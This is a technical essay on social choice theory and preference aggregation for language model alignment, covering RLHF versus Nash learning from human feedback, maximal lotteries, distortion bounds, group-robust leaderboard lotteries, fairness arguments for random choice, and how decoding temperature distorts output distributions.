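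The proof assumes that people value similar responses almost equally and therefore choose between them almost at random. Clones in voting theory need not satisfy this assumption, since everyone may prefer the same one. Suppose we weight red and green as near-duplicates, giving blue one half and red and green one quarter each. Red still wins, because it beats blue whenever green has more than a fifth of the weight. This example violates the assumption because everyone prefers red to green.

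Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The same model played three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art overtook them when the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The researchers say the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

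A drawback is that somebody has to choose the measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance and space of possible responses. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" look alike, but confusing them can kill a patient, so an embedding that places them close together would break the assumption behind the theorem. The measure also determines how much weight each opponent gets. A strange response far from all others gets a large weight, so beating it raises a reward more than beating a typical answer does.

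Robust rewards also don't guarantee a robust policy. If "cat" and "feline" both keep the reward that "cat" had, preference matching still outputs one of these two words two thirds of the time. Sampling in proportion to $w(y)e^{r(y)}$ would correct this if the two words split the original weight of "cat".

### Three kinds of independence

Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, while Xu and colleagues say that RLHF goes wrong by assuming it. Both claims are right because the two groups use the term in different senses.

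Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a version of Kenneth Arrow's condition, under which the collective choice between two responses depends only on how people rank those two. They argue that RLHF violates it because adding green switches the output from blue to red. Arrow's original condition concerns changes in rankings over a fixed list, but RLHF violates that too. When blue's three supporters falsely rank red last, nobody's order of red and blue changes, yet the output changes from red to blue.

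Xu and colleagues use R. Duncan Luce's condition on the probabilities with which people choose from a list. It requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to be the same whatever else is on the list. A choice model with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ always satisfies it, since the ratio is $e^{r(y) - r(y')}$, but people's choices don't always. Suppose people choose "cat" and "dog" equally often. If "feline" is then added and draws half of those who chose "cat", the ratio of "dog" to "cat" should rise from 1:1 to 2:1. Luce's condition doesn't allow this change, so it is incompatible with treating synonyms sensibly.

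The mistake has practical consequences when annotators pick the best of several responses. Xu and colleagues asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When they chose between one answer of each kind, the reward model trained on their choices correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher, but when they chose among one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5's higher. The three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. A developer who analyses such choices with Luce's model may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which kind of answer annotators prefer.

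The third version, from Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), applies Arrow's idea to lotteries. The collective comparison of two lotteries must depend only on people's preferences among the responses those lotteries can produce. Maximal lotteries satisfy this version because the expected margin between two lotteries involves only those responses.

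| Version | What other responses must not affect | RLHF | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | The choice between two responses | Fails | Fails for their odds |
| Luce | The ratio of two probabilities | Holds for fixed rewards | Fails |
| Brandl and Brandt | The comparison of two lotteries | Fails | Holds |

Added options can therefore still change a maximal lottery. Among the thirteen people, C beats A by eight to five, so if they are the only options, the maximal lottery picks C with certainty. Adding B completes the cycle and makes A and C equally likely. However, as Brandl and colleagues note, a maximal lottery always remains maximal after responses with zero probability are deleted.

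### Can one string beat all the others?

A string is a Condorcet winner only if it beats every other string, including versions of itself with one comma moved. If people don't care about the comma, the two versions tie and neither is a Condorcet winner. Having more options also makes cycles more likely. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with fifty.

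People may have firm views on every edit and still produce no winner. Suppose an answer has room for three optional caveats, and each of three people wants a different one. Each person would accept the other two caveats to get their own, but would rather leave those two out. Two of the three people would delete any given caveat, so a version with that caveat loses to the same version without it. But all three people prefer the version with every caveat to the version with none, so none of the eight possible versions beats all the others.

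A natural reply is to aim instead for the Smith set, the smallest group of strings that each beat every string outside it. If every phrasing of one answer beats every phrasing of all other answers, the Smith set contains only phrasings of that answer. NLHF without a penalty then always gives the answer the majority wants, and any randomness affects only the wording. This condition is demanding, since a clumsy statement of the popular answer may well lose to an eloquent statement of another. But it is enough for some group of good phrasings of the popular answer to beat everything else, including the clumsy phrasings.

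Membership in the Smith set is too weak a requirement on its own. In the caveat example, the set contains all eight versions, even the bare one, which everyone ranks below the version with all three caveats. A maximal lottery gives the bare version zero probability and can give each of the other seven a probability of one seventh.

The alternative is to treat answers, rather than individual strings, as the candidates. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters, which would also give each candidate more comparisons than a single string gets. But the share of people who prefer one cluster to another depends on which phrasings the annotators see, so a less popular answer can win because its sampled phrasing is better written. The developer also has to decide whether "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are safe for most people" count as one candidate or two, and that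 decision can change the result.

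## Welfare, intensity and compromise

A ranking doesn't show how strongly each person prefers one response to another. To see what a rule can lose by ignoring this, we assume that each person $i$ has a *utility* $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response $y$, and we judge a lottery by its average utility across people.

### The same rankings with different stakes

Suppose the three people with different favourites and a shared second choice each value their own favourite at 1, the other two favourites at 0, and the shared second choice at $c$. The table gives the average utility for a high and a low $c$.

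| | c = 0.9 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 40% shared response, 20% each favourite | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Best possible | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Random dictatorship does badly when everyone likes the shared response nearly as much as their favourite. The maximal lottery always outputs the shared response, even when everyone would be better off with an even draw among the three favourites. RLHF without a penalty does the same, because the shared response also has the highest Borda score. Halpern and colleagues mention a classic criticism that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

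The rankings are identical in both columns, so no rule that uses only rankings can be best in both. The mixture in the third row is the safest choice because it achieves at least 60% of the best average for every $c$ between 0 and 1, and no other lottery can guarantee more. Kim and colleagues' proportional policy produces the same lottery for these people, apparently by coincidence.

### Three leaders and anarchy

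The mathematician Scott Garrabrant illustrated the low-value case with a story in a series of posts that began with *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022). Three people must choose one of themselves as leader or have no leader, which is anarchy. Each values leading at 1, being led by one of the others at 0, and anarchy at some positive amount below one third. Anarchy beats each possible leader by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery always selects it. But all three would rather draw the leader at random, since this gives each an expected utility of one third.

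One objection is that life under a rival could be so terrible that a sensible person might accept anarchy to avoid a two-thirds chance of it. But by the definition of expected utility, a person who refuses that gamble values anarchy at more than one third, and then anarchy is the better outcome. The objection is therefore only to the story's numbers. The problem remains, because the votes are the same whichever numbers are right.

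Real politicians can also prefer a gamble to the Condorcet winner. *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* gives an example in which two parties in a mayoral race might agree to a fifty-fifty lottery between Smith and Jones because Brown would otherwise win.

### Lotteries over lotteries

The maximal lottery does not select the random draw because it is computed only from comparisons between individual candidates. Anarchy beats any particular leader by two to one, and the method does not take into account whether the three people prefer the draw itself to anarchy.

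Garrabrant proposed treating every lottery over the original candidates as a candidate itself. Each person prefers whichever lottery gives them the higher expected utility. He called a maximal lottery over these new candidates a maximal *lottery-lottery*. The rule picks a winner by drawing a lottery from the lottery-lottery and then a candidate from that lottery.

The outer draw is needed because lotteries can beat each other in cycles. Two of the three would-be leaders prefer a coin toss between themselves to an even three-way draw. The excluded person can then offer one of them a 60% chance of leading and keep 40%. The newly excluded person can respond by offering an even split to the person with the 40% chance. A symmetric solution gives each person a one-third chance of leading. It gives anarchy no chance, because everyone prefers an even draw among the three to anarchy.

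The proposal is not Condorcet consistent, since anarchy is the Condorcet winner but loses. It takes better account of how strongly people hold their preferences, but it doesn't protect minorities. A candidate still wins with certainty if it beats every other lottery in a majority vote, so if 51% of people care only about getting answer A, they get A every time.

*Open Problem in Voting Theory*, a later post in the series, leaves open whether a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. The post proves that one exists for any finite set of lotteries, because a game with finitely many options has an equilibrium. When all lotteries are allowed, there are infinitely many options, and the standard existence theorem for infinite games doesn't apply because it requires continuous payoffs. Here the payoffs can jump, since a tiny shift in probability can make a voter switch from one lottery to the other.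 A reader proposed a proof in the comments but withdrew it after doubting one of its steps.

This problem resembles the Colonel Blotto game, in which two officers divide their troops among battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Each voter corresponds to a battlefield, and the expected utility a lottery gives that voter corresponds to the number of troops sent there.

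A finite grid of lotteries would be enough in practice. In a test with three voters and three candidates, changing the fineness of the grid only moved the candidates' probabilities from 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323 to 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320. Collecting the data for language models would be harder, because annotators would have to report utilities or compare gambles between responses.

### Distortion

Ordinary comparisons may already contain some information about intensity, if people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to bound how much average utility a training method can lose. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of policy $\pi$. The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio

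$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_{\pi^*} U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the method produces from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that the method gets only half of the achievable average in its worst case.

If people always choose consistently, the welfare guarantees are weak. In the leadership example, the maximal lottery achieves an average of $c$ when an average of one third is possible, and $c$ can be arbitrarily small, so its distortion is infinite. Gölz and colleagues note that even the best randomized rule's distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses. Random dictatorship guarantees $1/k$ of the best welfare, where $k$ is the number of people, so its guarantee shrinks as the group grows.

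Gölz and colleagues instead assume that each person, rather than the population as a whole, follows a Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big).$$

The number $s$ measures how sharply choices follow utilities and is the same for everyone. For example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, which makes $s = \log 99$, or about 4.6. That person would pick a response worth 0.5 over one worth 0.4 about 61% of the time.

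Because of this inconsistency, the three leaders can beat anarchy. If anarchy is worth 0.2 to each person and $s$ is 4.6, each leader wins 51.5% of comparisons with anarchy. The person who wants the job almost always chooses it, while the other two, who only mildly prefer anarchy, often choose the leader. NLHF then gives anarchy no probability. If anarchy is worth 0.25, it still wins, and the average utility is 0.25 instead of the 0.33 that any leader would give.

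### A limit for every rule

Some information about intensity cannot be recovered. Suppose that 2.3% of people value response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 97.7% value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With $s = 4.6$, every pairwise share is one half (up to rounding). If each person judges only one pair, the data look like fair coin tosses whichever response is $a$. With many responses, any rule will therefore almost always fail to choose $a$ for some assignment of the labels.

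The average utility is 0.023 for $a$ and 0.0098 for every other response, a ratio of 2.34. The loss occurs because the curve $\sigma$ flattens as preferences get stronger. A utility gap of 1 moves a person's choice probability 49 percentage points away from one half, and a gap of 0.01 moves it 1.15 points. The strong preference is 100 times as large but counts only about 43 times as much, so the data understate it by a factor of 2.34.

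As the mild preference shrinks towards zero, this factor approaches

$$D(s) = \frac{s/4}{\sigma(s) - \tfrac12} = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}.$$

If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below $D(s)$ for every number of responses. With more comparisons per person, the bound still holds for any rule that gives a response at most $1/M$ of the probability when it loses to all the others, where $M$ is the number of responses. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda and maximal lotteries are such rules.

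The worst ratio occurs when almost everyone is nearly indifferent, so the absolute loss in this example is tiny. It can be large in other cases. If about 40% of people value $a$ at 1 and the rest value each other response at 0.35, the pairwise shares are again all one half, but the average utility is 0.40 for $a$ and 0.21 for each other response, a ratio of 1.9.

### NLHF reaches the limit

NLHF has a distortion of exactly $D(s)$, which no method can improve on without more information. The proof bounds the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines. Let $L = \tfrac14$ be its slope at zero, and let $\ell = (\sigma(s) - \tfrac12)/s$ be the slope of the line that joins its values at 0 and $s$. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

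$$\sigma\big(s(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; s\,(L u - \ell v).$$

If $u \ge v$, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most $sL(u - v)$. If $u < v$, it lies below the joining line, so the left side is at most $s\ell(u - v)$. Because $L \ge \ell$, neither bound exceeds the right side.

Now let $\pi$ be the NLHF policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average utility. NLHF wins at least half its contests against every policy, including $\pi^*$. Averaging the inequality over people and over responses from both policies gives

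$$0 \le P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \le s\,\big(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\big),$$

and therefore $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi) \le L/\ell = D(s)$. The developer never needs to know what $\pi^*$ is, because the equilibrium has to hold up against all opponents.

### RLHF does worse

RLHF without a penalty outputs the Borda winner, which only needs the highest average win rate. The proof for RLHF therefore has to use the straight-line bound twice. First, the Borda winner's average win rate is at least that of the best response $y^*$, which limits how much worse the winner can be. This limit also depends on $U(\mu)$, the average utility of the responses the developer shows to annotators. Second, the Borda winner wins at least half its comparisons against those responses, so $U(\mu)$ is at most $D(s)$ times the winner's utility. Combining the two steps gives a distortion of at most $D(s)^2$.

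Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which RLHF does worse than $D(s)$. In their example, $a$ ties with $b$ in direct comparisons, and $c$ beats $b$ by a hair. If annotators nearly always see $b$ as the alternative, $c$ becomes the Borda winner, although $a$ has a much higher average utility. For $s = 4.6$, their formulas give:

| Method, without a KL penalty | Distortion | Guaranteed share of the best average |
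|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2.34 | 43% |
| NLHF | 2.34 | 43% |
| RLHF | between 3.15 and 5.50 | between 18% and 32% |

For large $s$, NLHF's distortion is about $s/2$, while RLHF's is at least about $s$.

### With a KL penalty

To compare methods fairly, Gölz and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model, and compare each policy with the best one within the same limit. NLHF's distortion is still $D(s)$ for any reference model and any way of sampling the pairs. The proof is unchanged because the best permitted policy is one of the permitted opponents.

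RLHF can do far worse than before. Suppose that 97% of people value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0, while 3% value $b$ at 1 and the other two at 0. The developer compares $a$ and $b$ almost exclusively with $c$. With $s = 4.6$, $b$ wins 3.94% of its comparisons with $c$ and $a$ wins 3.90%, so $b$ gets the higher reward. Without a limit, this does no harm, because RLHF outputs $c$. But if the reference model almost never produces $c$ and produces $a$ and $b$ equally often, a suitable limit rules out $c$ but lets the policy choose between $a$ and $b$. RLHF chooses $b$, which gives an average utility of 0.03, although $a$ would give 0.19.

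In examples of this kind, the distortion grows exponentially with $s$, and it is unbounded if the developer can choose which responses to pair. These results require the comparison data to differ greatly from the reference model's output. That can happen when a developer reuses somebody else's dataset, but many developers sample the pairs from the reference model itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case.

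The NLHF bound also applies to the usual penalized version, but the guarantee is weaker. A penalized policy achieves at least $1/D(s)$ of the best average among policies that are at least as close to the reference model as it is. If the penalty is very strong, the policy stays so close to the reference model that even the best of these policies is hardly better, so a bad policy can satisfy the guarantee.

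### What the bounds depend on

The results depend most on the assumption that the consistency of a person's choices shows how strong their preference is. Someone with a mild preference for British spelling may still choose it every time, while someone who cares a great deal about a medical answer may choose carelessly because both options are long. The guarantee also weakens as choices become more consistent. If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one only 0.1% of the time, $D(s)$ rises to 3.46, and if they never do, there is no finite bound.

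The ratio also assumes that one person's utility of 0.5 is comparable to another's, and that zero has a fixed meaning. Adding the same amount to everyone's utilities would not change any comparison, but it would bring the ratio closer to 1. The analysis also assumes that the developer has accurate shares for every pair and can choose a policy of any form, so it leaves out the errors of a learned preference model.

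However, a developer could do better than the bound with more data from each person. If the same people judged the same pairs many times, the developer could estimate each person's utilities, up to a constant, and choose the response with the highest average utility.

### Groups behind the average

On leaderboards of language models, a good average can hide poor results for some groups of users. Each candidate is a whole model, and the voters are users who compare two models' answers. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores, so Gölz and colleagues' results for RLHF also apply to its top-ranked model. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that maximal lotteries, an alternative to this ranking, can favour models that serve some groups poorly.

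Their example has three models and two groups of users, English speakers and Spanish speakers. Majorities in both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but most English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while most Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Every majority is 80 to 20. If English speakers are slightly more than half of the users, the maximal lottery for the pooled votes always selects model 1, despite the Spanish speakers' preference for model 3. If English speakers are slightly less than half, the lottery switches abruptly to nearly equal chances for models 1 and 3.

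Khalaf and colleagues propose a *robust lottery*, which maximizes the lowest win rate across groups and opponents:

$$\max_p \; \min_{g} \; \min_{j} \; P_g(p \succ j),$$

where $g$ runs over the groups and $j$ over the models. Any weighted mixture of the groups then has at least the same guarantee, so nobody needs to know the groups' exact sizes. A developer can compute the lottery efficiently by linear programming. If one model never loses to another in any group, choosing it with certainty is a robust lottery. Adding inferior copies of a model also leaves the other models' probabilities alone.

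In the example, the robust lottery selects model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. The lottery wins at least 40% of the time against every model in both groups, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Model 2 gets a third of the probability only because it beats model 3 among Spanish speakers, even though 80% of the people in each group prefer model 1 to model 2. A lottery can therefore have a high guaranteed win rate against possible rivals without giving people the models they like best.

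Khalaf and colleagues tested this on real votes by dividing LMArena's data into four groups by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strongest on average but left a large gap for some languages. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Its win rate in the worst-served group was substantially higher at every budget they considered for running the models. They report better worst-case guarantees on three preference datasets, including this one.

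The robust lottery maximizes this measure, so some improvement was inevitable. The more informative result is that protecting four language groups took four different models. A lottery that protects language groups may still serve some professions or age groups badly.

Using one lottery for everyone is a severe restriction when groups want different things. If half of all people value only answer A and the other half only answer B, every lottery over A and B has an average utility of one half. A model that can tailor its answer to the user's group can achieve an average of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version of NLHF for assistants that have information about the user's group, for example from settings or saved conversations.

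Overlap between groups makes it hard to train a separate policy for each one. A user can be both a nurse and a Spanish speaker, and $K$ groups can produce up to $2^K$ combinations, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead maintain one lottery per group. For each user in training, they combine the lotteries of the user's groups and update them from that user's single comparison. With enough data, every group gets an average utility of at least $1/D(s)$ of what its own best fixed lottery would give it. The data needed grow only logarithmically with the number of groups, but a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many users in total as one that makes up 10%.

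The bound improves when a group's members agree. If nearly all of them share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, $D(s)$ remains the best possible guarantee.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF, which means the group got about 93% of its benchmark instead of 78%. A second test used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question, which are weaker evidence about people. The developer also has to list the groups before training, so an unlisted minority has no guarantee of its own.

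## Whether sampling is an acceptable way to settle disagreement

When we apply the axioms to a model's output distribution, we treat the distribution as a collective choice. But a probability of 0.6 for answer A can mean several things, some of which involve no collective choice.

### What a probability of 0.6 can mean

- *A chance device for one decision.* A town council asks a model once whether to spend a grant on a park or a library, having agreed to follow the answer. One draw decides for everybody.
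- *A division of many answers.* A million people ask the model the same question, and about 600,000 of them get A.
- *Uncertainty about a fact.* Somebody asks which of two rivers is longer, and the training text supports A a little more than B.

Voting theory fits the council best. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977), which contains the theorem on random dictatorship, assumes that a community must select exactly one of several mutually exclusive alternatives. An ordinary chatbot answer goes to one user, and the next user can get a different one. Most chatbot use therefore divides answers among users, and chance determines which users get which answer but hardly affects the totals. If each answer has a 60% probability of being A, the share of A in a million independent draws falls between 59.9% and 60.1% about 95% of the time.

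A 60–40 lottery and a 60–40 division can differ in value. Under expected utility, a person's satisfaction with a lottery is linear in the probabilities, but satisfaction with a division need not be linear in the shares. B's supporters might care a lot that their view appears at all and much less whether its share is 30% or 40%. If each person's satisfaction is the square root of their answer's share, a 60–40 division gives an average of 0.72, compared with 0.60 if everyone gets A. With linear satisfaction, the division's average is 0.52. Theorems that compare lotteries by expected utility, including Gibbard's, apply to divisions only if people value shares linearly.

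For the rivers, nobody's preferences matter. If 0.6 is an accurate estimate, a model that samples is right 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time. A model that answers "probably A" is more useful than either because it also expresses the uncertainty. The output distribution alone doesn't show whether its spread comes from uncertainty or from disagreement between people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a spread-out distribution may reflect either, and that a concentrated one may be entirely right when people agree.

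| Axiom | One decision | Many answers | A fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Equal chances to decide | Shares of the answers | No: probability should follow evidence |
| Condorcet consistency | The majority decides | Everyone gets the majority's answer | Only if majorities tend to be right |
| Ex post efficiency | Applies | Applies | No |
| Strategyproofness | Applies | Applies if people value shares linearly | Concerns honest beliefs, not preferences |
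| Clone consistency | Applies | Applies | Applies: rewording a claim doesn't make it likelier |

### Equal claims and equal chances

The philosopher John Broome has given one of the best-known defences of lotteries. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory. A claim is a reason to give someone a good that is owed to that person in particular, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, giving it to one of them treats them unequally. A lottery at least gives them equal chances, though one still gets nothing.

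On Broome's theory of fairness, when two people have equal claims to a good that cannot be divided, the only perfectly fair outcome is to give it to neither. He accepts a lottery when the benefit of giving the good to someone outweighs the unfairness that remains. Declining to take a side is a language model's equivalent of giving the good to neither, so on this theory it is fairer than sampling, even if it is less useful.

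The theory supports proportional sampling less well than one might expect. *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (Lazenby 2014) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one, where all six have equal claims. For Broome, the fairest procedure is to toss a coin, because everyone then has the same chance of rescue. If a population splits 60–40 between answers A and B, the analogous procedure is also a coin toss. Random dictatorship gives everyone the same chance of being the one who decides, but it gives A's supporters a 60% chance of getting their answer and B's supporters a 40% chance.

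Broome also holds that claims ought to be satisfied, and A satisfies more of them. Weighing this against fairness could justify giving A a probability between one half and one, but the theory gives no reason to choose 0.6 in particular.

It is also doubtful that annotators have claims here. Piller remarks that someone who needs an onion for dinner has a claim on very few people, perhaps only on a neighbour they have helped. An annotator's preference about what a model tells strangers seems a weaker basis for a claim than a user's need for a good answer. If the claims belong to users, a developer could ask them what they want, and would have less reason to draw lots.

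Critics of Broome dispute how much a chance is worth. Piller discusses Brad Hooker's example of a medicine that one person needs to save their life and another needs to save a little finger. Even a lottery weighted 999 to 1 would put the life at risk, and Hooker finds it completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't call for a lottery when claims are so unequal, because neglecting the stronger claim would be much more unfair. Lazenby would go further and consider chances only after making the outcome itself as fair as possible. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object to weighted lotteries altogether, but Sharadin rejects their objection in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. Random dictatorship avoids the problem of weights by giving everyone the same chance of being drawn, however much is at stake for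 them.

Someone who accepts lotteries may still not want a language model to run them. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that lotteries are fair because they give each person an equal chance, and that this can be a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one that people suspect of bias. Sampling from a trained model is like a natural lottery, since its probabilities depend on the pretraining text and the reference model as well as on the annotators. The town council would do better to agree on the options and their chances, and then use an ordinary random number generator.

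### Objections to leaving it to chance

Gibbard did not recommend random dictatorship, in which a ballot is drawn from a hat. He lists it among his "unattractive" examples and describes the whole class of strategyproof rules as "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". He took the theorem to show that strategyproofness requires giving up too much. Using only a little chance does not solve the problem, since Barbera (1977) proves in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* that any such rule that respects unanimity is either dictatorial or manipulable.

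This objection is serious when a single random draw decides for a whole town. It is much weaker when a million answers are drawn separately, because their totals barely vary, but separate answers raise other difficulties.

Each user sees one draw and isn't told that the model could have given the other answer. Two users who ask the same question get different answers 48% of the time. Sampling also doesn't settle the disagreement for a user who keeps asking, since the chance of getting B at least once in five tries is 92%. A developer could give each user the same draw every time, but then 60% of users would never see B.

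Separate draws can also produce a combination nobody wants. Suppose 60% of people want higher taxes and more spending, while 40% want lower taxes and less spending. If the model draws separately on the two questions, it recommends a mismatched budget 48% of the time. A random dictatorship over whole budgets avoids this by following one person on both questions. A model can do the same within a conversation, because its earlier answers influence its later ones, but not across conversations that share no memory.

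Random dictatorship also selects a dangerous option favoured by a small group in proportion to the group's size, and repeated draws increase the risk. If a model carries out a task in 50 steps and makes a fresh draw at each, it has about a 39% chance of choosing, at least once, an option favoured by 1% of people. Removing dangerous options before the draw seems to me the right design, since nobody has a plausible claim to have others harmed. But this moves much of the decision into the screening, and the lottery does not determine who should do that.

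### What decoding does to the lottery

*Decoding* is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. The sampling temperature $T$, set to 0.5 in some of the earlier examples, replaces each probability $p(y)$ by

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/T}}.$$

For two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the effect is large:

| Temperature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
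| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A policy can therefore be proportional after training and still never output the minority's preferred answer when it is run at temperature zero. With only two answers, temperature zero also makes the output Condorcet-consistent, so someone who favours majority rule may welcome it. With more answers, it selects the most probable one, which needn't be a Condorcet winner.

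Maximal lotteries also lose their guarantee at lower temperatures. For the thirteen people whose majorities form a cycle, the lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 5/13, 3/13 and 5/13, and no other policy beats it. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 42%, 15% and 42%, and a policy of always answering C narrowly beats this one. At temperature zero the model outputs either A, which loses to C by eight to five, or C, which loses to B by nine to four.

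Another common setting, *top-p* sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold. If three answers have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5% and the threshold is 90%, the third answer is never chosen. The procedure depends only on probability, so it may remove a dangerous answer or a reasonable minority view.

When answers are longer than one token, temperature zero doesn't reliably select the most probable one, because the model picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose three answers begin with "Yes" and have a probability of 20% each, while a single answer begins with "No" and has a probability of 40%. The model starts with "Yes", which has a total probability of 60%, and ends up with an answer half as probable as the "No" answer.

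Leaving the temperature at 1 avoids these distortions, but it helps only if the model's probabilities are already right. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to toss a biased coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Across the paper's tests, the best method that required no training removed only 19% of the error.

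### How closely the probabilities follow opinion

Researchers usually measure how closely a model's output distribution matches people's opinions by using multiple-choice survey questions that people have already answered. They can read the model's probabilities for the option letters, or ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a third method, in which the model writes 30 simulated answers at once, but uses the stated percentages because earlier work found that they matched people's answers best.

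The two main methods give quite different results. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared them in *Speak vs. Know*, using World Values Survey data from 66 countries and regions. They told three open models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, to answer as a typical member of each population. The alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and falls the further probability has to move along the answer scale. The table gives the range over the three models.

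| Measure | Option probabilities | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 0.77–0.80 | 0.84–0.88 |
| Accuracy of the top answer, with credit for near misses | 0.75–0.81 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Entropy (people: 0.77) | 0.17–0.51 | 0.83–0.87 |

On a four-point scale, a score of 0.78 means that respondents would have to move by about two thirds of a step on average. The models were about equally good at finding the most common answer with either method, but the option probabilities put far too much weight on one or two options. The two methods gave different top answers on about 37% of questions, so a model can describe a population fairly well and still tend to give an answer that its own description ranks below another.

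Part of the concentration may come from the instruction's wording. It asked for a *typical* member, and giving the most common answer nearly every time is a reasonable way to follow it. The written percentages may score well partly because they are flat. Without any instruction to imitate a country, one model's percentages matched Mongolian opinion better than they matched opinion in 64 of the other 65 populations, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly across the answers to these questions.

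They also propose averaging the two distributions, with a weight chosen to preserve the model's top answer. Over six models and three datasets, this raised agreement with the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the share of probability that would have to move to match human opinion from 28.8% to 33.8%. The average summarizes the model better but doesn't change its output.

Arabi and colleagues found the same gap with distributions unrelated to opinion. On five families of distributions, their small model gave the correct family and parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets, but its samples were far off. The median error was between 0.37 and 0.82, on a scale where 0 matches a perfect sampler and values near 1 mean almost no overlap. Larger untrained models did no better on the families held out for testing.

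Their remedy is to train on the error directly. For each prompt the model produces a group of samples, and a sample with outcome $x$ gets the reward

$$2\big(q(x) - \hat p(x)\big),$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability and $\hat p(x)$ is the fraction of the *other* samples with that outcome. If the target for A is 60% but 80% of the other samples are A, each A gets −0.4, while each B gets +0.4. Rewarding the group as a whole would not work, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which would leave every sample with zero. After training, the model gave heads a probability of 4.1% for the biased coin, much closer to 0.5% but still eight times too high. On the held-out families, the median error was 0.38. Training also improved sampling from opinion distributions stated in the prompt.

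This produces proportional output more directly than preference matching does, because it requires no reward model or Gumbel assumption. But it needs a finite list of outcomes and a known target, so a developer still has to ask people for their first choices.

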